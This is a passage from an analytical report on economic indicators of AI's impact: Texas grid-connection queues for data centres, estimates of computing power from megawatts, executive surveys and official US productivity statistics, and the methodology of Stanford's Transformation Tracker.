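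The share of this queue that will be built is unknown, because the queue is too new to have a track record. For comparison, developers built 13% of the generating capacity that applied to join US grids between 2000 and 2020, according to Berkeley Lab figures in Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). The same rate would turn 474 gigawatts into 62, about two thirds of the 91.1-gigawatt record that Texas set in July 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because nearly three quarters of the power on the list has no study behind it.

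Even the bottom row needs care. lli-radar put operating demand at 3.9 gigawatts in March, so April's 5.9 looks like a rise of about 50 percent in a month. But the power that ERCOT had approved to switch on barely changed, from 9.0 gigawatts in March to 9.1 in April. Sites that already had approval may have started drawing more, or the March and April operating figures may have been calculated differently. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines the operating figure as the sum of each site's highest consumption ever, even if the peaks came at different times.

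### Why queues overstate demand

A company that wants one data centre may request grid connections for several. If it needs 500 megawatts and applies to four utilities to see which can connect it soonest, the queues will show 2,000 megawatts. It will withdraw 1,500 of them when it picks a site. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the Texas requests to large cloud companies shopping around like this.

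Other requests come from speculators, who hope to sell land with a grid connection. Joining the old Texas queue took little more than an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Even a $100,000 fee may not deter speculators. If a connection adds $20 million to a site's value, the fee is worth paying when the chance of success is above 1 in 200.

Howland (2026) reports in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* that the head of Vistra, a large power company, blames speculation by developers for inflated grid connection queues across the country, especially in Texas. Vistra has mixed incentives when it comments on demand, because high expected demand helps its share price but also encourages rivals to build power stations.

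The inflated numbers then reach official forecasts. In April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast showed peak demand of 367,790 megawatts, about four times the record. ERCOT had considered scaling requests down to match the share of past projects that switched on as planned, but decided instead to plan new lines around projects that pass a stricter screening.

### What happened when applicants had to pay

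AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus, provides the clearest test. It stopped signing new data-centre agreements in 2023, when requests exceeded the capacity of its lines. In July 2025, the state regulator approved a tariff that requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A company that reserved 500 megawatts and used 200 would pay for 425. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

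The queue total fell sharply in the same months that companies were announcing record spending on data centres, so an analyst who used it as an indicator could have wrongly concluded that demand for AI was falling.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, was less strict at first. Applicants for sites of 75 megawatts or more must pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show that they control the land and disclose overlapping requests. The minimum fee is the same for every project, so it gives applicants no reason to request less capacity. For a 1,000-megawatt site, it comes to $100 per megawatt.

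The queue more than doubled in the nine months to August 2026. Regulators were still writing the detailed rules, and some developers may have hurried to file before the old process closed on 10 July.

The screening came with a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies competing projects together instead of one by one. Developers had to submit technical studies and other data by 10 July to take part. They did so for about 205 gigawatts of projects, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026), or 43% of the August queue. Nearly the same share remained in Ohio, though the match is probably a coincidence.

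Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that only about 300 of 1,800 waiting projects took part. Those projects averaged nearly 700 megawatts, compared with fewer than 200 for the others. Larger projects were therefore more likely to take part, which is some evidence against assuming that the largest requests are the least serious.

The screening was harsher at Oncor, the utility for the Dallas area. Its queue held 312 gigawatts at the end of September, but it had submitted only 45 to Batch Zero. ERCOT provisionally accepted 24 of those without further study and put the other 21 into the study. The categories are also hard to interpret. Oncor's figures count 10 of the 24 gigawatts as "already energized", though only 5.9 were operating in the whole state in April. The 10 gigawatts are most likely the amount the sites are permitted to draw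 rather than their actual use.

In August 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the process. Projects that fail verification could lose these places, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit in December (Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

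Even contracted load looks too large to be a forecast. AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, reported 41 gigawatts of contracted new load by 2030, 88% of it from data centres and crypto firms. That is 45% of the Texas grid's record demand, and a single utility would have to connect it in about four years. AEP warns that the timing depends on available resources.

### The internet's electricity in 1999

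People have overestimated computing's electricity use before. In May 1999, Huber and Mills argued in a Forbes article, *Dig more coal – the PCs are coming*, that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, that computers of all kinds used about 13%, and that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Investors and politicians repeated the figures for years.

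Mills got the 8% by multiplying the number of devices by an assumed power draw for each. The calculation used about 1,000 watts for a typical personal computer and its accessories, but a computer and monitor of the time drew less than 200 watts. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked each line of the calculation, replaced the assumptions with measured values where they had them, and cut the total by a factor of eight, to around 1%.

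Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001) then estimated from equipment counts and measured power that office and network equipment used 74 terawatt-hours a year, about 2% of US electricity. Including telephone networks and the manufacture of electronics raised the share to 3%.

The forecast was even further off than the estimate. Ten years later, data centres used about 2% of US electricity. Efficiency also kept improving, and Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found that computing in the world's data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018 while their electricity use rose 6%. Anyone who had used power demand to estimate the growth of computing in those years would have missed nearly all of it.

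The sceptics' success in 1999 is a poor reason to dismiss today's growth. They were right because they relied on measurement, which now shows a steep rise. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centres' share of US electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, because AI servers spread faster than efficiency improved. In Texas, however, only 5.9 gigawatts are operating, compared with 474 gigawatts of connection requests.

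### From megawatts to computing power

The calculation that misled Huber and Mills, power per device times number of devices, also links a site's electricity to its computing power:

chips = power in use ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per chip

computing power = chips × operations per second per chip

The overhead ratio is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The remaining power goes mainly to cooling. Power per chip has to include a share of the power used by the processors, cables and storage around it.

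The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Abilene campus plans to draw up to 1,200 megawatts. The chip figures come from Nvidia's specifications. A rack of 72 GB200 chips needs about 132 kilowatts, which is 1.83 kilowatts per chip, or about 2 including equipment outside the rack. Each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. The older H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts on the same basis and can perform 1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The allowances for equipment outside the rack are assumptions within the normal range for large new sites.

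| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in use (megawatts) | 840 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Overhead ratio | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Power for computers (megawatts) | 600 | 960 | 1,091 |
| Chip | H100 | GB200 | GB200 |
| Kilowatts per chip | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.83 |
| Number of chips | 429,000 | 480,000 | 596,000 |
| Operations per second | 0.4 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The number of chips varies by a factor of only 1.4, but computing power varies by a factor of 3.5, because older chips need less power and do much less computation. Knowing which chips a site has is more useful than knowing its exact megawatts. The reported order of 400,000 chips gives 1.0 × 10²¹, so the middle estimate is about a fifth too high, which is close for a calculation that needs only one number from the site.

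Estimates of what the site could train have a larger error. Running for 100 days at 30% of its theoretical speed, the middle case would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is roughly 150 times what GPT-4 needed, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. But if the owner used nine tenths of the site to answer customers' questions, the training run would use only 15 times as much computation as GPT-4's. How the owner divides the site matters more than everything in the table, and it can't be inferred from megawatts.

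### Checks from builders and satellites

Construction spending shows whether planned sites are turning into buildings. The Census Bureau publishes the value of private data-centre construction every month, and in June 2025 the annual rate was about $40 billion. At $11.7 million per megawatt, that would build about 3.4 gigawatts a year nationwide. Building all the data centres in the Texas queue would take 125 years at that rate, or about 42 if the rate tripled.

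The series covers buildings, which are the smaller part of a data centre's cost. Soto and colleagues suggest comparing it with official figures for spending on computers, although those include ordinary office machines, and with the capital spending of large technology companies. Capital spending increasingly leaves out capacity that these companies lease from others. If it kept rising while construction levelled off, builders might have run short of power or equipment, or money might be moving from buildings to software.

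Satellite images help fill in details about individual sites, which is useful in Texas because ERCOT doesn't publish them. The Texas Tribune reported that private trackers had power estimates for fewer than half of the state's planned data centres. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling capacity has to roughly match its power supply. Epoch AI uses images to identify and count cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and checks the result against building permits and company statements. The images also show when work starts and stops.

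They can't show which chips are inside or whether the machines are running. Some cooling units may be spares, which would make a site look bigger than it is.

Satellite images can reveal sites that never joined a queue. ERCOT explains that a site with no grid connection generally falls outside the grid connection process. The Abilene campus combines grid power with its own gas generators and batteries, so its grid request alone could understate its total power demand. Queues therefore miss some projects that have been built. They also overstate demand because they include projects that nobody will build.

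The best near-term figure for Texas is the roughly 3.9 gigawatts of large loads that *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026) listed as due to connect in the last quarter of 2026. Since February 2026, every large site has had to go through a stability check five to eight months before it first draws power. The 3.9 gigawatts is less than 1% of the queue, but it would add about two thirds to the large-load demand operating in April. Researchers can check it against later figures within months, which they can't do for a request with a 2031 start date.

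### What a power deal can tell us

Power is a useful early signal because developers can order chips and hire engineers within months, but restarting a reactor takes years, and building a transmission line can too. The sites that will have power in 2028 therefore show roughly how much computing could exist then. This sets a loose upper limit on the largest training runs, which matters because much of the improvement in AI models has come from training them with more computing. The contracts are also expensive, so they are better evidence of what companies believe than speeches about the future of AI.

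The limit is loose because the same electricity does more every year. Epoch AI estimates that the work leading chips do per watt grows about 1.4 times each year, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of nearly three each year. A developer with a fixed supply of power and new chips could therefore get almost four times as much from that power after a year. No company replaces all its chips that often, but a capability jump could still come from a site whose power supply hadn't changed.

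It is harder to judge how much the buyers know. The people signing contracts at leading laboratories have seen models that the public has not, so a sudden rush of contracts from one laboratory might reflect a result it hasn't announced. But companies also sign because their rivals are signing, and the two motives look the same from outside. Other investors mostly read the same news as everyone else, so their deals add little information. Heavy spending can also be a mistake, as it was when telecommunications companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

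Power deals are an even weaker warning of an automation wave, because they don't show whether firms have adopted AI in their work. If firms are slow to do so, a new data center may sit partly idle or serve consumers asking chatbots everyday questions. Growth in total US electricity use would be a better sign of a changed economy, but it would come much later.

Cancellations may be more informative than announcements. Companies have many reasons to announce a deal, including publicity and a place in the queue, but fewer reasons to abandon a site after paying for the connection. If several large developers cancelled signed agreements within a few months, while electricity prices and interest rates were steady, that would suggest they had lowered their forecasts for AI. The Texas audit will also remove projects from the queue, but many of those will have failed on paperwork or never had a customer,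 so a smaller queue in 2027 won't by itself mean that developers expect less from AI.

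## Productivity data from firms

Electricity contracts indicate how much AI use developers expect, while productivity data measure whether the firms that buy AI get more done with the people and equipment they have. A wave of automation would eventually have to appear in productivity data, because replacing workers with AI means producing as much with fewer hours of work. So far executives report small gains, and causes other than AI could explain the recent rise in official US productivity figures.

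### Labour productivity, TFP and revenue per employee

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises only when a firm gets more from the same workers and the same equipment. With Y for output, L for hours and K for capital, the formulas are

labour productivity = Y ÷ L

TFP = Y ÷ (Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ)

where α is capital's share of income, about 0.3 for the whole economy. For small changes, TFP growth is roughly labour productivity growth minus α times the growth in capital per hour.

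Suppose an accountancy firm with 20 employees works 40,000 hours a year and completes 20,000 tax returns, or 0.5 per hour. It buys computers and software that increase its capital by 20%, and then completes 22,000 returns in the same number of hours. Its labour productivity has risen 10%, but its total factor productivity (TFP) has risen only about 4%, calculated as 10 − 0.3 × 20, where 0.3 is the weight given to capital. The other 6 points come from having more equipment per worker, which economists call capital deepening.

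Few companies publish their hours or count what they produce, so people usually quote revenue per employee instead. The table shows the same firm, without the new equipment, through several changes. The firm starts by charging $200 a return. The last column includes the contractor's hours.

| What changes | Employees | Returns | Price | Revenue per employee | Returns per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
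| Nothing | 20 | 20,000 | $200 | $200,000 | 0.50 |
| The firm raises prices by 10% | 20 | 20,000 | $220 | $220,000 | 0.50 |
| A contractor takes over five people's work | 15 | 20,000 | $200 | $267,000 | 0.50 |
| The firm lays off four people and the rest work an eighth longer | 16 | 18,000 | $200 | $225,000 | 0.50 |
| AI makes everyone 10% faster | 20 | 22,000 | $200 | $220,000 | 0.55 |
| AI makes everyone 10% faster and competition cuts prices by 10% | 20 | 22,000 | $180 | $198,000 | 0.55 |

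A price rise and a real productivity gain from AI produce the same revenue per employee in the table. Outsourcing produces a higher figure than either, although nobody works faster. In the last row, the firm is more productive but its revenue per employee falls.

The official US figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), avoid most of these problems. They adjust output for inflation and count the hours of employees, owners and unpaid family workers across the business sector, so outsourcing within the country mostly moves hours from one firm to another. Services are still hard to measure. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimates.

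### What executives report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 senior finance executives how AI had affected their firms in 2025 and what effects they expected in 2026. An earlier version of the paper counted 748 responses, of which 603 came from the CFO Survey, a quarterly panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The rest came from business associations and Duke alumni. The median firm had 118 employees.

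The team measured productivity in two ways. One was a direct question about output per worker. In the earlier version, Baslandze and colleagues report that executives credited AI with an average gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The other took the executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue and on headcount and subtracted one from the other:

implied productivity growth = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on headcount

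If an executive thinks AI added 0.5% to revenue and cut staff by 0.1%, the implied productivity gain is 0.6%. The average implied gain was also 0.6% for 2025, a third of what executives reported directly, and 1.8% for 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues think that the benefits are real but slow to reach revenue, because staff are still experimenting and better quality doesn't immediately bring in more money. They point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026, which fits a delay of about a year. Another possible explanation is that executives are too optimistic. Neither measure comes from company accounts, and the executives who forecast that revenue will catch up are the same people who reported the larger gain. Repeating the survey could help settle this. If executives look back on 2026 and their estimates again imply a gain of about 0.6%, optimism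 would be the better explanation.

Firms expected AI to have a small effect on headcount. Weighted to match the economy, their answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI (error range 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of employment. Finance and high-skill services account for about three quarters of the loss. Firms with at least 500 employees expected their headcount to fall by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected slight growth. Half of all firms said AI would replace no roles.

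Most of the implied gain therefore comes from higher revenue. The gain was largest at firms that bought AI to improve their products or reach more customers, and it had no clear link to cutting labour costs. This is a reason to be careful about adding up gains across firms. If AI helps one insurer win customers from another, the first insurer's revenue per employee rises, but the industry produces no more per hour.

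Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, and 89% saw no effect from AI on productivity over the previous three years.

| AI's effect on productivity | Past | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues, direct question | +1.8% in 2025 | +3.0% in 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied | +0.6% in 2025 | +1.8% in 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | +0.29% over three years | +1.4% over three years |
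| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | +0.24% to +0.29% over three years | +2.3% over three years |

Both surveys found that gains have been small and that executives expect more. However, the finance executives reported a larger gain in one year than the US executives in the other survey reported in three. Some of the difference may come from the answer categories. Baslandze and colleagues offered "1 to 5%" as the smallest gain and counted it as 3%, while Yotzov and colleagues counted any gain below 5% as 2.5%. The samples and the kinds of executive also differ.

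Yotzov and colleagues checked their panels against past outcomes and found that executives forecast their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead. That is a good reason to trust the executives' sales forecasts, but it doesn't test whether they can tell how much of a change AI caused.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish research, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, used official pay records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. It estimated that chatbots had near-zero effects on earnings and employment as of 2024, for both workers and workplaces. The same project found that young workers' job losses were no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. If AI had made staff much more productive, their pay or the number of people employed would probably have changed, though employers can also keep a gain as profit.

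### From a faster task to a faster firm

Experiments on single tasks consistently find gains from AI, usually much larger than those executives report for their firms. Soto and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in the firm absorb much of the benefit.

Suppose a software company has a team of five people who write new features and five who check them. Each feature takes 20 hours to write and 20 to check, and everyone works 40 hours a week, so the team finishes ten features a week. Then an AI tool halves the writing time.

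| | Features per week | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | |
| Writers are twice as fast, and everyone keeps the same job | 10 | 0% |
| Some writers move to checking | 13.3 | +33% |
| Some writers move to checking, but AI-written features take 25 hours to check | 11.4 | +14% |

In the second row, the writers could produce 20 features, but the checkers can still handle only ten. The team gains nothing until the company reorganises it. Even then, doubling the speed of half the work raises output by a third at most.

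The gain is smaller still for the whole company. If this team does a tenth of the company's work, the company saves 2.5% of its hours in the 33% case and about 1.3% in the 14% case. The implied gain that finance executives expected for 2026 falls in that range.

Forecasts for the whole economy use the same kind of arithmetic but differ widely. Yotzov and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to US TFP over ten years with Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that it could add 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. The forecasts differ largely because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take on and how much it will save on each. Both predate the rapid growth of AI agents, which can remove some bottlenecks by doing the checking as well as the writing.

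### Did AI raise US productivity in 2025?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the ADP payroll study, argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on US productivity was finally visible. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade.

The argument relied on two new numbers, a government revision that cut estimated 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000 and an estimate that the economy had kept growing quickly. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson giving fourth-quarter growth as 3.7%. But *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes GDP as "tracking" 3.7%, which means it was a running estimate made before the official figure.

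The job revision was real, but it explains little of the increase. It removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of 1% of all US payroll jobs, which raises productivity growth by roughly a quarter of a point at most. The 3.7% GDP growth figure was also too high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* puts growth for the quarter at an annual rate of 0.7%, down from an earlier official estimate of 1.4%. Growth of 0.7% instead of 3.7% leaves output about 0.75% lower at the end of the quarter, which takes about 0.2 points off growth for the whole year.

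On 5 March the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first figure for productivity growth in 2025, an increase of 2.2%. It also reported growth of 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, so 2.7% was a reasonable estimate of the change during the year but too high for the annual average. In November the Bureau revised several years of data after an annual update to the national accounts.

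| Productivity growth | All nonfarm business, before revision | All nonfarm business, after | Nonfinancial corporations, before revision | Nonfinancial corporations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

In both the earlier and the revised data, nonfarm business productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, when fewer firms used AI. For nonfinancial corporations, the earlier data showed productivity growth rising slightly in 2025, but the revised data showed it slowing. Anyone who had treated the earlier corporate figures as a sign of AI's effects would have had to retract that reading.

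Other causes could have produced a rise of this size. Chicago economist Syverson (2026) dates the acceleration to mid-2022, when productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to 2.2%. AI investment was still small then, and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. Syverson concludes that AI probably didn't start the acceleration but may be contributing to it now.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that output has been growing at about the same pace as in 2013–2019, while growth in hours worked has slowed by about 1.3 points a year. Firms that kept surplus staff after the pandemic could produce that pattern by letting them go, without any new technology.

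The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* lists other possible explanations for productivity growth. Tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, which raises the average among the remaining workers. A fall in temporary employment also raised the average. Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that data centres and related investment supplied roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not its customers become more productive. Soto and colleagues caution that imports of computer equipment offset much of this contribution in some quarters.

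Some evidence does support Brynjolfsson. Ma quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who found that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown thinks over-hiring explains the earlier job cuts but not the later ones. Brynjolfsson himself said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

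The more basic problem for early warning is that productivity growth of 2.3% is ordinary. US productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947, and was nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Syverson thinks the economy could absorb gains like those from past technologies, but that there might be trouble if AI added 5 to 10 percentage points a year, which has never happened across a whole economy.

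The 2026 data show stronger productivity growth but are no more stable than earlier figures. In November, the official estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.6% at an annual rate. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, though growth over the full year was only 2.4%. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year, but statisticians calculate output for this measure from companies' costs and incomes, and profits per unit of output had risen 18.7%. November's revision also cut this series by 0.8 points for 2025.

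### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by AI exposure. The top group included information, finance, and professional and business services, and the bottom group included construction, utilities, transport and hospitality. Labour productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the three trends have been fairly consistent over time, so the faster growth seems to predate AI's effects. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap in growth rates as possible early evidence that AI is raising productivity.

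Syverson used reported AI adoption instead of exposure. Syverson multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked to get its contribution to national productivity growth. For example, a sector with 10% of hours and 2% growth contributes 0.2 percentage points. Syverson then compared the change in this contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of the sector's firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment.

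Productivity gains were larger in sectors that used more AI, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Retail accounts for much of the weakness, because its productivity growth sped up sharply although few retailers use AI. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, though Syverson acknowledges the risk of dropping an inconvenient sector after seeing the result. Another limitation is that about half of the period studied came before ChatGPT. Causation could also run the other way, because Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI.

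### The productivity J-curve

Firms have to train staff and redesign their work before they benefit from a major new technology. Accountants record the cost of this effort but rarely count what it creates as an asset. Measured productivity can therefore dip at first and rise steeply later, in a J-shaped curve.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. In the first year, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's processes around AI. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls 10%. If the same ten had built an office, the national accounts would have counted the building as output. In the second year, all 100 return to production and make 110 units using the new processes. Measured productivity rises 22%, although each worker makes only 10% more than at the start. Measured TFP is also too high, because the redesigned processes help produce the goods but aren't counted as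 an input.

Syverson, who developed the idea with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, says that for earlier technologies the phase in which productivity growth is understated could last well over a decade. Slow measured growth therefore wouldn't show that AI was having no effect. Brynjolfsson interpreted the strong 2025 figures as the start of a "harvest phase". If weak growth is taken as a sign that firms are investing in AI and strong growth as a sign that they are harvesting the benefits, no productivity figure could be evidence that AI is having no effect.

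The J-curve theory can still be tested, though, most usefully by looking at the unmeasured investment itself. In the example, redesign work lowers growth only in the year when workers move into it. If ten workers did it every year, output would be lower than it might be, but the redesign work would no longer reduce growth. So if AI use was widespread and firms' spending on reorganisation had been level for several years, but productivity growth was still around 1.5%, the J-curve could not explain the weak growth.

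The theory also predicts that firms that reorganised early will see productivity fall at first, then pull ahead of similar firms that did not. Researchers could choose a period in advance, say four years after the heaviest spending, and count it against the theory if the early investors had no lead by then.

There is already some reason to doubt that the typical firm is making much hidden investment. Baslandze and colleagues found that median planned AI spending for 2026 was $357 per employee at small firms and $258 at large ones. A company with the median revenue and headcount in their sample brings in about $390,000 per employee. Spending of less than 0.1% of revenue is too small to explain a large loss of output, so any large hidden investment would have to be staff time. Asking firms how many hours their employees spend redesigning work would be a cheap way to measure it.

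There is also disagreement about how long AI's productivity gains will take to appear. Brynjolfsson said in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits, but he expects AI to be much faster because it needs no specialised hardware or skills. If he is right, a long delay could not explain a decade of weak productivity growth.

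According to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity would grow at least 1.8% a year through the 2020s. The official nonfarm business measure grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, so Brynjolfsson would win on that measure even if growth fell to about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. The bet is a fair test of optimism about growth but a poor test of AI's effect on productivity, since much of his lead comes from years when few firms used AI.

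### Leading or confirming

National productivity figures mostly confirm changes that are already under way. The first estimate comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends, but one quarter means very little. Haver Analytics finds that even four-quarter averages are volatile and that stable patterns start to appear only over eight quarters. Total factor productivity takes longer to settle. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its 2024 figure in March 2025 and raised it to 1.5% that December (*Revised total factor productivity 2024*, 2025).

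The boom of the 1990s offers a test of how early a rise in productivity growth can be detected. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. The paper also runs the model on data ending in 1997, after the boom had begun. The probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was again higher, but neither was conclusive. This test used revised data, so people at the time would have been even less certain.

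Executives' forecasts may give some early warning. In the British part of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives in early 2025 expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over the next three years. Around the end of the year, they expected a 1.4% reduction, while the productivity gain they expected had risen only from 1.5% to 1.9%. British firms that expected cuts thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. The researchers plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year. A sharp rise in expected gains across many industries would be worth taking seriously, though executives have never had to forecast an automation wave. Like job postings, these surveys would lag behind a jump in AI capabilities.

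Productivity data may be most useful for interpreting a fall in jobs that is already visible in other sources. If employment and output both fell in industries exposed to AI, weak demand would be the more likely cause. If output held up, firms might be using AI or might only be cutting surplus staff. Productivity gains from cutting surplus staff should fade within a year or two, because firms can cut a surplus only once. In an automation wave, hours worked would keep falling while output grew.

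## Combining indicators without raising false alarms

Each source discussed so far can mislead by itself, so it makes sense to check several. But the more series someone watches, the more likely it is that one will look alarming by chance, and several can mislead at the same time for the same reason. Both problems affect the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, which rates twelve US economic series by how strongly each points to explosive growth driven by AI.

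### From Nordhaus's tests to twelve series

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which advances in computing and AI would make growth speed up without end. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the tests: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock.

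It dropped two others because they are hard to measure. Estimates of how easily capital can replace labour are difficult to keep up to date, and nobody regularly publishes figures for productivity gains that the national accounts miss. The last test, a rising ratio of capital to output, is ambiguous because AI could push the ratio up or down. Companies might build data centres long before AI raises output, which would raise the ratio. Once machines were driving growth, each unit of capital would produce more and the ratio would fall.

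Five of the twelve series come from Nordhaus's tests, and the lab added the other seven. This table groups together series that measure similar things.

| Group | Series | Rating, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output growth | Neutral |
| Growth | Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Growth | Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Capital's income | Capital's share of all income | Strong |
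| Capital's income | Capital's share of spending on electronics, through the whole supply chain | Neutral |
| Capital's income | The highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information capital | Computing and other information equipment, as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Information capital | Software, as a share of software and R&D | Mild |
| Information capital | Software and R&D, as a share of all business fixed assets | Strong |
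| Energy | Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Energy | Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Financial markets | Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |

To illustrate the supply-chain shares, suppose a company sells a server for $100. It spends $60 on chips, pays $10 in wages and keeps $30 for the owners of its factory. The chipmaker pays $12 of its $60 in wages and keeps $48. Capital therefore receives $78 of the $100, or 78%. A capital share of 100% would mean that machines were building machines with no paid human work at any stage.

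Overall, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in July. When it launched the tracker in June under the name "Takeoff Tracker", it had rated seven series neutral, three mild and two strong, using data up to May. One more series had therefore reached "mild" by July. The lab has a rule for rating each series but describes none for combining them, so its overall verdict is a judgement.

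### Slow data, with one exception

The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators", because a real transformation should eventually appear in output, productivity and incomes. None of the twelve series comes from job postings, payrolls or layoff announcements. This avoids many of the problems with private data, such as changes in how employers advertise, but it also means the tracker would detect a transformation later.

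The real interest rate is the exception, because it depends on what people expect. The lab measures it with the yield on ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which investors trade every day. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Chow and colleagues formalised this argument in 2025. Rates should also rise because capital would earn more in an automated economy.

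A standard formula from growth theory gives a rough idea of the size:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors came to believe there was a 10% chance that growth would average 12% a year over the next decade, the ten-year rate would rise to about 3.7%. A modest change in beliefs could therefore move the rate years before growth changed. But a rise of 0.7 points is not unusual. Real rates rose by more than that in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, and large government deficits can push them up too.

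### How the lab rates a series

The lab fits a statistical model to each series and checks whether recent values are unusually high. For a series that is a share, such as capital's share of income, it first takes the logit, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), because a share must stay between 0% and 100%. Then it follows four steps.

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model lets a deviation from the line persist for a while, as a boom or a slump does.
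2. It uses the model to simulate many alternative histories and refits the model to each one, which shows how far off the estimated trend could be by chance.
3. From each refitted model it simulates the years after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 value.
4. It compares the one-year average of the real data with the range of simulated one-year averages.

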